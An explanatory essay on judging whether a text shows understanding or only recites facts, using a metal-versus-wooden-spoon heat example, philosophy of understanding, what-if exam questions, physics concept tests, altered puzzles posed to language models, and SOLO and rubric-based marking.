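# Checking whether a text shows understanding or only recites correct facts

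## What understanding adds to knowing the facts

Checking for understanding means deciding, from what someone has written, whether they could use the content or only repeat it. Teachers do this when marking essays, examiners when questioning candidates, and AI developers when grading their systems' output. Understanding a subject means grasping how its facts depend on one another, and it shows when a person uses those facts correctly in new cases. Someone who only recites can produce correct statements but can't use or connect them. Both kinds of writer can produce the same sentence, so checking whether each sentence is true doesn't distinguish them.

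### Two answers about a spoon

A metal spoon and a wooden spoon have lain in the same room all day. Why does the metal one feel colder? One writer answers with a list of facts:

> Metal conducts heat well. Wood conducts heat badly. Heat flows from warm things to cold things. Both spoons are at room temperature.

Another writer gives a connected answer:

> The hand is warmer than either spoon, so heat flows out of the hand. Metal draws that heat away faster than wood does, so the skin cools faster on the metal. We feel the temperature of our own skin, so the metal seems colder.

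Every sentence in the list is true, and a marker who gave a point for each relevant fact might well give it full marks. But the list leaves out the hand and doesn't show which fact leads to which. A reader who already knows the explanation will fill in what is missing, perhaps without noticing.

The connected answer matches the physics. *Material recognition based on thermal cues* (Ho, 2017) explains that skin at rest is usually warmer than the objects around it. On contact, heat leaves the skin, and the change in skin temperature determines how cold the object feels.

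If both spoons are in a hot sauna, heat flows from them into the hand, and the metal one feels hotter than the wooden one because metal delivers heat faster. If both are at exactly skin temperature, no heat flows either way and they feel alike. The writer of the connected answer can work out both results by applying the same explanation to a different starting temperature. Someone who has only memorised the list can't do this, and if they concluded from it that metal is the colder material, they will predict that the metal spoon feels cold in the sauna.

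A formula in Ho's review shows how one set of dependences covers all three cases. Each material has a contact coefficient, the square root of its thermal conductivity times its heat capacity per unit of volume, which measures how readily it takes heat from the skin. Write *e* for this coefficient. Rearranging Ho's formula for the temperature at the surface where skin and object meet gives:

contact temperature − skin temperature = (object temperature − skin temperature) × *e*(object) ÷ [*e*(object) + *e*(skin)]

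The difference between the two starting temperatures determines the direction of the change, and the fraction with the coefficients determines its size. The fraction is about 0.95 for aluminium and 0.16 for foam, which can stand in for wood as the poor conductor. With skin at 32 °C and a room at 20 °C, the skin surface falls to about 20.6 °C on aluminium but only to about 30.1 °C on foam. With the objects at 80 °C, the same fractions give about 77.8 °C and 39.6 °C. In Kuhtz-Buschbeck and Hagenkamp's *Cold and heavy* (2020), a study of how an object's temperature alters its felt weight, volunteers began to feel heat as pain at an average of 43.6 °C, which lies between those two temperatures. With the object at 32 °C, the difference is zero, so the material has no effect. The formula is a first approximation, since real skin cools over several seconds and blood rewarms it, but to get the three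 cases right a person needs to know only what the change depends on, not how to do the arithmetic.

### Dependence, control and new cases

Philosophers discuss this kind of case as understanding-why, which they distinguish from understanding a whole subject such as thermodynamics. They usually think knowledge can come in isolated pieces, so a person can know that it is raining and know nothing about why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook, and so knows a lot but seems to understand very little.

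Stephen Grimm argues that understanding adds a grasp of how things depend on one another. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, follows the philosopher James Woodward in treating this grasp as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A person who has it can anticipate how a change in one factor will alter another. In later work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Grimm compares what a person grasps to a map whose points are variables without fixed values, with arrows from each variable to those it affects. For the spoon, arrows run from the object's temperature, the skin's temperature and the material to the flow of heat, then to the change in the skin, and then to the sensation. Setting the object's temperature to 80 °C and following the arrows gives the sauna case. The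 fact list gives values for some of the points but omits most of the arrows.

Alison Hills describes understanding in terms of what the person who has it can do. She calls this "cognitive control", and *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* (Morita, 2024) lists the six abilities it comprises. People who understand why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can infer the effect from the cause and the cause from the effect, and can make both inferences in similar but not identical cases. For instance, if someone who understands the spoons example heard that one of two objects in a hot room burned a hand and the other did not, they could say which was probably the metal one. Explaining is the easiest of these abilities for a reciter to fake, since the words may be someone else's. Inference in a similar case is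 much harder to fake, because the memorised explanation does not contain the answer.

Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt put that last kind of performance at the centre. In a passage Hannon quotes in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, Elgin says that grasping an account is at least partly knowing how "to wield it to further one's epistemic ends". The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a car mechanic who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding* reproduces de Regt's criterion that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations". In the spoon example, a student falls short of de Regt's standard if they can put numbers into the contact formula but have no idea whether the metal will feel hot or cold until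 the result appears.

### Whether this is more than knowledge

Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding*, denies that understanding needs an ability of its own. In Sullivan's example, a fire marshal tells a homeowner that his house burned down because old 9-volt batteries sparked and set light to their box. The homeowner knows how such batteries behave, and sees how the fire began and how it could have been prevented. He then tells his young daughter that the house burned down "because old batteries caught fire". She knows the cause but has no idea how a battery could start a fire, and Sullivan agrees that she does not understand. But Sullivan argues that the father's extra abilities are the same in kind as those behind ordinary knowledge, which already requires responsiveness to changed conditions. For example, to know that a traffic light is red, a driver must be someone who would have got the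 colour right had it been different.

Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding consists in knowing explanations, and that people understand better the more they grasp of the correct explanations and the relations between them. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, a review of Khalifa's book, Ylikoski (2019) recounts the argument that knowing an explanation takes the same abilities as understanding, which Khalifa calls "especially unspecial".

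He is right at least that understanding comes in degrees. The connected answer about the spoon shows some understanding, but its writer may not realise that thickness matters. As Ho points out, a block of aluminium generally draws more heat from the skin than a piece of foil because it can store more. A writer who explains the sauna correctly could therefore still be wrong about foil.

Morita's reply to Sullivan depends on which ability a person uses to learn a cause. A student reads in a trustworthy chemistry book that the pyramid shape of the ammonia molecule makes it polar, with a slight positive charge at one end and a slight negative charge at the other. She uses skill to judge that the book is reliable, so she knows the cause. But skill in judging books doesn't enable her to work out from the bent shape of a water molecule that water is also polar, and if she can't do this, she doesn't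 understand why ammonia is polar.

Morita also discusses a harder case, from the philosopher Xingming Hu. A child believes that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but cannot say what would have happened without the push. Intuitively, she does not know the cause either. Hu concludes that knowing a cause already requires being able to answer some what-if questions. Morita agrees but explains this differently: anyone who has the concept of a cause can see that, other things being equal, removing the cause removes the effect. This exchange matters more to a marker than the dispute over classification. Anyone who knows what "because" means can say whether the metal spoon would still feel colder if it conducted heat no better than wood, but a writer needs to know the mechanism to say correctly how the spoon would feel in a sauna.

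Grimm classifies understanding as a kind of knowledge, but one that involves a richer kind of assent than agreeing to a proposition. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022) reports that virtually all philosophers agree that someone can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, for instance by learning it by rote. Most think such a person lacks the ability to reason with the explanation, though they disagree about which inferences count. We can therefore test for reasoning before philosophers settle whether understanding reduces to knowledge.

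### Explanations taken on trust, and the feeling of having understood

A marker cannot identify understanding just by looking for connecting words such as "because". In Grimm's example, the gauges in his 1991 Volkswagen go dead, and a mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. He now has an excellent reason to accept that the gauges are dead because of the switch, but he does not grasp how a bad switch could have that effect. Further explanation may not help, since a student can accept every step of a proof, and every remark about how one step supports the next, on the word of a trusted teacher and still not see why the theorem holds.

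"The metal spoon feels colder because it conducts heat better" is a true sentence about a connection. A pupil who heard it from a good teacher is right to believe it and write it down, but may not know that the metal would feel hotter in a sauna.

Philosophers disagree about how far one person can pass understanding to another by telling. Myles Burnyeat held that expressing knowledge often imparts it, but expressing understanding normally does not. Others reply with everyday cases. If you ask a colleague why she is late and she says "traffic", you understand at once. Telling seems to work when the hearer already has the right concepts, and most people know how traffic affects a journey. This would also explain the Volkswagen case, since Grimm did not know how an ignition switch affects a gauge. A reader cannot tell from the sentence alone how much of this background knowledge its writer had.

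Feeling that one has understood something does not settle whether one has. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned that a poor explanation may remove a questioner's perplexity and still be no good as science, and de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Grimm gives an example that shows why it is not sufficient. Someone finds the refrigerator warm, notices the unplugged cord and thinks that explains it. In fact a short circuit stopped the refrigerator, and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. The person feels they understand but is wrong about the cause. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle when they are badly mistaken.

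It is less clear whether someone can understand something without feeling that they do. Finnur Dellsén describes a schoolgirl who has failed every assignment that year and then derives Pythagoras's theorem on her own. Her attempt looks to her just like all the failures, yet Dellsén judges that she plainly understands the theorem. He uses the story to argue that understanding does not need justification, but Hannon doubts the verdict. Linda Zagzebski would reject it, since she holds that nobody can understand without understanding that they do. A marker can leave this question open, because the feeling does not appear on the page. Ylikoski points out that people use the feeling to judge when they need to learn more and when they know enough to explain, so a student who has it too early will probably stop learning too early. Markers have this feeling too, and an answer may seem clear to them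 largely because they already know the subject.

### What a text is evidence of

A text is stronger evidence that its writer understands the subject if it would be hard to produce without understanding. Suppose that half of a class understands the spoon example, and that the textbook prints the connected answer. Nine in ten of the pupils who understand write that answer, and so do six in ten of the others, from memory. Of the pupils who write it, 60 per cent understand, only slightly more than the 50 per cent in the whole class. Now suppose that the teacher asks about the sauna and about spoons at skin temperature, neither of which is in the textbook. Nine in ten of the pupils who understand get both right. The others guess among "hotter", "colder" and "the same", and one in nine of them gets both right. Of the pupils with two correct answers, 89 per cent understand.

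The two short replies are stronger evidence than the full explanation only because they were harder to write without understanding. If next year's textbook included the sauna case, most of that advantage would disappear. The same text can therefore be stronger evidence from one writer than from another, depending on what each has read.

A bad answer needs the same care, because the writer of the fact list may have understood the spoon and thought the connections too obvious to spell out. Others can predict how a thing will behave without being able to put that knowledge into words. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* allows for this, and treats correct prediction over a range of circumstances as one rough measure of understanding. In science, according to the paper, a person must also be able to explain. Whether a marker should demand an explanation depends on what the mark is for.

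### When the writer or the marker is an AI system

A language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. For most of its training, it predicts the next piece of a passage, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next piece more probable. Standard explanations of why metal feels cold are common in such text, so a model may readily produce the connected answer whether or not it understands it.

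An LLM judge is a language model prompted to mark a text. It receives the question, the answer and often a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a score or a verdict.

A reward model scores answers, and developers use those scores as the reward when they train another model, called the policy. To build a reward model, developers commonly collect pairs of answers, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score.

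In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the policy writes answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the policy's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. This process repeats with new questions. Developers can also use an LLM judge's scores in place of the reward model's. The procedure uses only the scores, so if the fact list about the spoon scores as high as the connected answer, training does not favour the connected one.

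## Writing questions that recall cannot answer

The sauna question gave better evidence about the pupils than the original spoon question because their textbook did not contain its answer. An examiner can ask someone to state a fact, explain it, apply it to a new case, or say what would change if one condition changed. The evidence usually gets stronger in that order because the person is less likely to have read each successive answer somewhere.

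### Four questions about the spoon

| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| State the fact | Which conducts heat better, metal or wood? | Metal. |
| Explain it | Why does the metal spoon feel colder than the wooden one? | It draws heat out of the hand faster, so the skin cools faster. |
| Apply it to a new case | A metal tray and a wooden board are at room temperature. You put an ice cube on each. Which cube melts first? | The one on the tray, because metal delivers heat to the ice faster. |
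| Say what one change would do | Someone has been holding snow, and their skin is at 15 °C. The spoons are still at 20 °C. Which spoon feels colder? | The wooden one, because heat now flows into the hand, and metal delivers it faster. |

A pupil can answer the conductivity question with one memorised sentence and the explanation question with three or four. The ice question is harder to prepare for because nobody touches the tray or the board, so the pupil has to see that the ice has taken the place of the hand. Pupils who left the lesson thinking metal is cold will expect the ice cube on the tray to last longer than the one on the board.

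The snow question catches a subtler mistake. A pupil could get the sauna question right with the rule of thumb that cold metal feels colder than cold wood and hot metal feels hotter than hot wood. In the snow question nothing has happened to the spoons, so a pupil who relies on this rule will say that the metal one still feels colder. But the hand is now cooler than the spoons, so the metal one should feel warmer. Ho's contact formula gives a skin surface temperature of about 19.8 °C on aluminium and 15.8 °C on foam.

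Someone guessing between metal and wood will get each of these two questions right half the time, so a marker needs either a reason with each answer or several such questions.

### Bloom's taxonomy and its verbs

Teachers usually classify exam questions with Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of six kinds of thinking. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002) lists the original categories, from simple to complex, as knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. The taxonomy's creators assumed that each category required mastery of the ones before it. The revised levels, which the University of Saskatchewan's *Level of learning audit for exam questions* (2025) recommends to its instructors, are remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create.

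"Understand" has a narrow meaning in the revised Bloom's taxonomy. It is the second level, roughly the old "comprehension", and a pupil can reach it by giving an explanation they have learned. The conductivity question belongs under "remember", the explanation question under "understand" and the ice question under "apply". What-if questions have no level of their own, and the snow question is partly application and partly analysis. Mahidol University's *Bloom's Taxonomy (Revised)* (2015) defines analysis as breaking material into parts and determining how the parts relate to one another and to the whole.

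Lord and Baviskar, in *Moving Students From Information Recitation to Information Understanding*, complain that college science courses consist of detailed facts and that most exams test recall, so students spend their time on terms and definitions. They urge instructors to write more questions at the middle and upper levels of Bloom's taxonomy. This is good advice, but an instructor can appear to follow it just by changing a question's verb. Guides to the taxonomy list verbs for each level, such as "compare" and "distinguish" for analysis or "judge" and "assess" for evaluation. "Analyse why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one" uses an analysis verb, but a pupil can answer it by reciting the textbook's explanation.

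Labels can mislead in the same way. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) with separate knowledge-based and reasoning-based questions. One knowledge question asks which method is most appropriate for finding out whether a molecule contains halides. A sample question labelled "Reasoning-based" asks which scanning mode of an atomic force microscope best balances tip safety with other needs. Both ask for a judgement about what is best, and someone who had read a good manual could probably answer either from memory.

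The University of Saskatchewan's audit uses two better checks. The first is whether someone could answer the question after reading a textbook entry without really understanding it, and the second is whether students must use what they know in a context they have not met before. Both depend on what the student has already seen rather than on the verb in the question, so the same question can be at different levels for different people. For example, the ice question tests memory for a pupil whose teacher has demonstrated the melting ice cubes.

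### The argument for what-if questions

In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) argue that what-if questions can measure how well someone understands a phenomenon. They start from the premise that understanding is an ability, so they would judge machines as examiners judge students, by what they can do rather than by the mechanisms in their heads.

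The next premise comes from de Regt, one of the paper's authors. He holds that a person understands a phenomenon scientifically if they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent, and rests on a theory intelligible to them, for example because they can recognise its consequences without calculating.

Barman and colleagues then recast this skill as the ability to infer how the phenomenon would differ in other circumstances, an ability that what-if questions test. They conclude that the wider the range of what-if questions a person can answer correctly, the better that person understands the phenomenon.

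Some of their examples change a quantity already in the explanation, such as the stiffness of a spring with a weight on it. Others introduce something from outside, such as the spring breaking. For the spoon, moving to a sauna changes a quantity in the explanation, whereas putting on thick oven gloves introduces something new. A glove slows the heat far more than either spoon does, so the two spoons feel nearly alike through gloves. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) extends the argument to manufactured things and adds questions about design changes, such as what would happen if a saucepan's wooden handle were steel.

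Some critics would reject the opening premise. Barman and colleagues cite the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who doubts that language models understand anything, since they do not reason as human or animal brains do. Barman and colleagues reply that they see no clear reason why different mechanisms could not also produce understanding. The disagreement matters little to someone examining a human candidate, because both sides accept that exams give some evidence of what people understand.

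People can memorise the answers to what-if questions. Barman and colleagues say that answering such questions requires a person to have an explanation and know how to use it and where it stops applying, but this is true only if the person has not already seen the answer. To guard against this, their guidelines recommend keeping answers off the internet, varying the questions and testing more than once. They also suggest measuring a teacher's success by testing the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material the second time.

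New questions are not enough by themselves, because a person can memorise a rule that covers many cases. A pupil who has memorised that metal exaggerates heat and cold can answer correctly for a sauna, a freezer and a car parked in the sun, but all three questions test the same rule. The questions about snow and gloves each test a different dependence. Barman and colleagues ask for a broad range of inferences, and a wide spread of conditions matters more than a large number of questions.

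They also hold that anyone who can answer what-if questions should be able to answer why-questions, which seems too strong. A park keeper may know from experience that metal benches scorch in July and freeze in January, and so predict both correctly, without knowing why.

Someone may understand a subject and still fail these questions. Barman and colleagues note that de Regt's test of intelligibility is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. People who can recognise a theory's consequences find it intelligible, but so may some people who cannot. A reviewer suggested that understanding might require only the ability to answer what-if questions. Barman and colleagues answered that under a test built on this idea, everyone who failed those questions would count as equally ignorant, even though some could still give a good explanation and so understood something. They therefore keep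 simpler questions in the test and weight the questions differently.

They also recommend making why-questions harder to answer by recitation, either by using unusual contrasts or by asking why two things resemble each other. An examiner might ask why a marble worktop feels cold, as the metal spoon does, although marble is not a metal. Pupils can also fail for ordinary reasons, as when one who has never heard of a sauna guesses that it is a kind of swimming pool.

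### Students who solve the problems and miss the concept

Physics teachers have good evidence that students can pass exams without understanding the ideas behind them. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test on Newton's concept of force. Its questions offer the Newtonian answer alongside answers that common sense suggests, such as that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving, or that the heavier of two colliding objects exerts the greater force. Most physics professors at first thought the questions too trivial to be informative, and then were shocked by their own students' results.

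More than 1,500 high-school students and more than 500 university students took the test. The average for the 612 students in regular Arizona high-school classes rose from 27 per cent before the course to 48 per cent after it. On the regular course at Arizona State University, the average rose from 52 to 63 per cent. Harvard students averaged 77 per cent after their course, slightly below the score of about 80 per cent at which Hestenes and colleagues consider that a student can be said to think in Newtonian terms.

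They add that students with only moderate Inventory scores may do well on conventional tests and get good grades. Many conventional problems only require putting numbers into the right equation, and experienced teachers have learned to avoid qualitative problems that their students find too hard. This is an observation from teaching, since the paper does not compare grades with Inventory scores.

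Students can also grasp concepts without gaining the skill to use them in harder problems. This evidently happened in one class at Arizona State. Two instructors there taught the same preparatory course, and their classes finished with similar Inventory averages of 63 and 68 per cent. On a separate test of problem-solving, the first class averaged 61 per cent and the second only 43. Hestenes and colleagues suggest that students need about 60 per cent on the Inventory before they can solve problems effectively, which fits these figures only if students need other things as well.

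Even on this test, a right answer could come from wrong reasoning. Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their choices. Students who had the relevant Newtonian concept rarely chose a wrong answer, but students fairly often chose the Newtonian answer for a non-Newtonian reason (a false positive). One question on combined forces failed because students could reach the correct answer by assuming that the stronger force wins. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat a score as an upper limit on a student's understanding, except perhaps when it is above 80 per cent. PhysPort, a website on physics teaching, lists later work by Hull and others (2017) on measuring the effect of false positives.

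Hestenes also interviewed 16 first-year graduate students who had studied physics for several years, and only two understood buoyancy. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle but did not know that a pressure difference within the fluid produces the upward force.

Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, asked students in Korea how many textbook problems they had solved. The estimates ranged from 300 to 2,900 and averaged about 1,500. The students had little trouble with formulas and mathematics, but they still had many of the well-known difficulties with basic mechanics, and the number of problems they had solved correlated only weakly with their conceptual understanding.

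Students are unlikely to remember accurately how many problems they have solved, and errors in their estimates may have weakened any correlation. But poor memory cannot explain why students who had solved hundreds of problems still held the standard misconceptions.

*A Framework for Understanding the Impact of Integrating Conceptual and Quantitative Reasoning* (2025) reports that students given a quantitative problem about electric circuits wrote down the standard equations and solved them for the power. Given a conceptual problem, they often went with a gut feeling. In one study, students did better on conceptual problems after solving matching quantitative ones, and many noticed the similarity and used it. This suggests that some students had the knowledge they needed but did not see that it applied. An examiner who wants to know whether students will make the connection unaided should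 ask the conceptual question first.

### Familiar problems with a detail changed

Examiners can easily write a new question by altering a well-known one. Someone who recognises the original and stops reading will give the original's answer. Hestenes and colleagues found a similar effect by accident. Two of their questions depend on the fact that heavy and light objects fall with the same acceleration, and students did much better on the one that resembled what teachers usually discuss in class.

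Researchers often test language models with altered versions of well-known problems, and the Monty Hall problem is a favourite. In the original, a game-show contestant faces three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door B. The contestant should accept. Door A had a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, so B and C together had a two-in-three chance, and with C ruled out, B has all of that chance. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still advised switching for the usual reasons, although the contestant could have seen where the car was. About a year later, models were getting this version right.

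In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) wrote a new version of the Monty Hall problem in which the contestants are survivors of an apocalypse. They gave it to 20 language models in April 2025. All 20 advised switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat to a car. Collins and Thorne also explained the original problem and its solution to a group of people, then asked them the new version. Of the 14 replies, they set aside two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the original solution. The other ten all mentioned that the goat might now be worth more. Several concluded that the contestant should stay with box A, which has a two-in-three chance of holding a goat.

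The excluded replies cannot account for a gap this large, but the question explains part of it because it doesn't specify what the contestant wants. If the contestant wants the car, switching is still right, as one of the human respondents pointed out. The people had also just heard the ordinary version, so they had reason to wonder why it was being asked again with an apocalypse added, a hint the models didn't have. The question therefore partly tests whether someone can guess what the questioner has in mind. Specifying that the contestant is starving and wants a goat would give the question one right answer and test the reasoning about chances more directly.

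Collins and Thorne argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people discuss a problem in writing and the discussion reaches the models, through training text or deliberate correction by developers. They therefore expected models to handle the apocalypse version within a year or two. But a model that had become better at reasoning would also handle it, so later success on the same prompt cannot show which explanation is right.

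A new variation would be more informative, and Collins and Thorne report one in which nobody can see through the doors, but the goats leave droppings as they walk in. ChatGPT answered correctly, and Collins and Thorne admit that they are puzzled by how it did so. This result counts against their claim that models fail on questions that nobody has discussed in writing. Their panel of models is also more than a year and a half old, so its answers are a poor guide to what current models would say.

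Their idea of overshadowing is more useful to a question writer. They use the term for cases where so much has been written about the standard version of a problem that a model gives the standard answer even when a small change to the problem has made that answer absurd. They take two examples from Nikhil Anand. Anand described a dead cat being put in a box with a nuclear isotope and asked for the probability that it would be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50 per cent, as if this were Schrödinger's cat. Anand also asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat, in a boat that holds the farmer and one animal. The model had the farmer take the goat across, leave it there and go back, as in the old puzzle with the wolf and the cabbage.

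Collins and Thorne say that overshadowing is another possible explanation for the apocalypse result, besides the lack of written discussion. An examiner can test for it by making the same change in an unfamiliar story. If the model then answers correctly, the famous version was probably interfering. If it still fails, it may be unable to make the inference.

Researchers have also used altered questions on a larger scale. GSM-Symbolic (2024) turned school arithmetic problems into templates, so that the names and numbers could change while the reasoning stayed the same. Models of that time scored lower when only the numbers changed. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) uses WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open what-if questions, with 113 on science and technology, 79 on the humanities and social sciences, and 28 on a mixture. Each question states what has changed and has its own rubric. Its creators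 used background material to work out which mechanisms and constraints a good answer should respect, but they did not fix a single correct conclusion. The score covers both the chain of causes and the explanation as a whole.

Answers to open questions are harder to memorise and harder to mark. The snow question has one right answer, which a marker can check in seconds. A question about how history would have gone without some invention has many defensible answers, and a fluent writer can fill a page with plausible consequences. Markers then rely largely on the rubric, rather than the question, to tell understanding from recitation.

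### Faults to look for in a question

The most common fault in a question is that its answer is already available. In the benchmark for AI scientists, two independent experts review each question and reject any that a person could answer by finding the source online or in a standard textbook. An examiner can do a simpler check by searching for the question in two or three different wordings. The ice question would do badly, since melting ice on metal is a popular demonstration. For a school class, it may be enough to check the textbook and lesson notes, but it is safer to assume that a language model may have been trained on anything published. Discussing a question in class also makes its answer available, and Hestenes and colleagues warn that teachers who do this with Inventory questions can no longer use the Inventory for assessment. Questions about the writer's own submitted text avoid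 much of this problem, because no book discusses that text.

Changing two things at once is a less obvious fault. Suppose the examiner warms the metal spoon to skin temperature, heats the wooden one to 80 °C and asks which feels warmer. The right answer is the wooden one, but a pupil who believes that metal is naturally cold will also choose it. If a pupil answers wrongly, the marker cannot tell which change confused them.

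A writer who changes one condition in a question may change a second by accident. Ten minutes in a sauna warms a person's skin, so the question should say that they touch the spoons as soon as they enter. The change can also be too small. A reader can answer the question about metal that conducts heat no better than wood just by understanding the word "because".

Finally, a person may fail a question because they misread it. Hestenes and colleagues dropped two interesting questions from an early version of the Inventory because students misread them more often than not. Ten of the 16 graduate students Hestenes interviewed had moderate to severe difficulty with English text, usually because they overlooked small words such as prepositions. What-if questions are especially easy to misread because the condition may depend on a single word. In the snow question, a pupil who misses "still" may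 assume that the spoons have been out in the snow too.

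## Marking connections instead of counting facts

A marker who wants the connected answer about the spoon to score above the list of facts needs criteria that mention connections. In 1982, John Biggs and Kevin Collis published a scale that helps with this, called SOLO ("structure of the observed learning outcome"). Its five levels depend on how the parts of an answer fit together.

| SOLO level | What the answer does | An answer about the spoon |
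|---|---|---|
| Prestructural | Misses the point | Metal is a cold material. |
| Unistructural | Gives one relevant fact | Metal conducts heat well. |
| Multistructural | Gives several relevant facts without joining them | Metal conducts heat well. Wood conducts heat badly. Heat flows from warm things to cold things. Both spoons are at room temperature. |
| Relational | Joins the facts into an explanation | The hand is warmer than the spoons, so heat flows out of it. Metal takes the heat away faster, so the skin cools faster and the metal feels colder. |
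| Extended abstract | Carries the explanation over to new cases | How a thing feels depends on which way heat crosses the skin and how fast. So metal feels colder than wood in a cool room and hotter in a sauna, and tiles feel colder than a rug. |

### Where a list becomes an explanation

The boundary between the multistructural and relational levels is the one that matters when checking for understanding. A pupil can get from one fact to several by learning more sentences, but more sentences of the same kind never make an explanation. If the pupil adds that skin is at about 32 °C, that wood contains air and that metal is shiny, the result is still a list, now of seven facts.

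One quick test is to change the order of the sentences. The multistructural answer in the table makes just as much sense in reverse order, but the relational one stops making sense. The word "so" is weak evidence that two facts are connected. For example, in "Both spoons are at room temperature, so metal conducts heat well", the second half doesn't follow from the first.

Programming teachers have used the same boundary. Clear, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Reliably Classifying Novice Programmer Exam Responses using the SOLO Taxonomy*, studied exam questions that asked beginners to explain short pieces of code in plain English. For code that added up a list of numbers, one student wrote, "This method returns the sum of the numbers in the array", and all three raters called the answer relational. Another student described the code line by line, from setting a variable to zero to returning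 it, but never mentioned a sum. All three called that answer multistructural, although it contained far more detail.

A third student described the loop at length and mentioned only in the last sentence that the code returns the total. The raters called this answer relational because of that sentence and treated the rest as redundant. This seems the right way to mark answers about the spoon too. If an answer contains the explanation, a marker has no reason to take marks off for the unconnected facts around it.

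Experts are more likely than beginners to give relational answers. Qahmash, Joy and Boddison (2017) describe an earlier study with questions of this kind, in which half of the students gave multistructural answers and seven of eight experts gave relational ones. Some students may have listed the steps because they thought they were being asked for a list. But *Going SOLO to assess novice programmers*, a study of 120 exam scripts, found that many students still listed the steps when the instruction was less ambiguous.

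Few questions invite an extended abstract answer. Clear and colleagues left that level out because students asked to explain a piece of code have little opportunity to reach it. A pupil asked only why the metal spoon feels colder has no reason to mention saunas, so a marker who wants to see the explanation applied to a new case should ask about one.

### Whether people who make connections understand more

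Crediting connections makes sense only if the people who make them tend to understand. Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989), in *Self-explanations*, recorded students thinking aloud while they studied worked examples in mechanics. The students who later solved problems well had produced many explanations of their own, in which they worked out the conditions under which each step applies and tied the steps to principles.

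Suppose a worked solution sets the sum of the forces on a hanging weight to zero. One student copies the step, while another copies it and adds that the weight is not accelerating, so by Newton's second law the forces on it must cancel. The second student will know not to take the same step for a weight in an accelerating lift.

Only eight students took part, so the result is suggestive at best. They were also talking to themselves with no marks at stake, whereas pupils who know that connections earn marks have another reason to write them down. The explanations may also have produced some of the understanding they revealed. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a further analysis of the same investigation, concludes that students filled gaps in their understanding of the principles by explaining the examples.

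### Holistic, analytic and yes/no rubrics

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics. The marker gives one overall judgement with a holistic rubric, scores several qualities separately with an analytic one, and answers a series of yes/no questions with an atomic one. Each type makes it easy to miss that an answer is recited, but for a different reason.

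Holistic marking lets the marker notice that an answer's points don't connect, but if the marker fills in the missing connections, the mark doesn't show it. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of marking in economics and medicine, nevertheless found that human raters agreed better on overall performance than on individual criteria. They reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and on only 5 of 31 in economics. When a marker adds up many criteria, disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel.

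Analytic marking gives explanation its own mark, but high marks for other qualities can make up for a low one. Suppose a teacher gives up to five points each for accuracy, clarity and explanation. The list about the spoon explains nothing, but it could still get five for accuracy, five for clarity and one for explanation, a total of 11 out of 15, or 73 per cent.

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) describes a similar case on a larger scale in Korea. It examines the marks that three university students of Korean gave to 30 school-level argumentative essays, six written by school students and 24 by four language models. On a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria, the models' essays averaged 71.79 and the school students' essays averaged 53.44.

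| Criterion (maximum) | Students | Language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Paragraph structure (5) | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sufficient evidence (5) | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Logical connections between sentences (5) | 3.33 | 4.50 | +1.17 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
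| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

Spelling and formal register carry 15 of the 100 points but account for 44.7 per cent of the models' lead over the students. The criterion closest to a connection between ideas carries five points, and the models gained little more than one point on it. The totals alone could therefore exaggerate how much better the models argued.

Polish explains only part of the models' lead. Without spelling and register, they would still be ahead by about ten points, partly because their essays had more evidence and better-built paragraphs. The comparison also has weaknesses. It used only six student essays, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are old. The markers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed at the source of each essay as they marked it. They also agreed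 poorly about creativity and natural phrasing, so other readers might not put the students ahead on those criteria.

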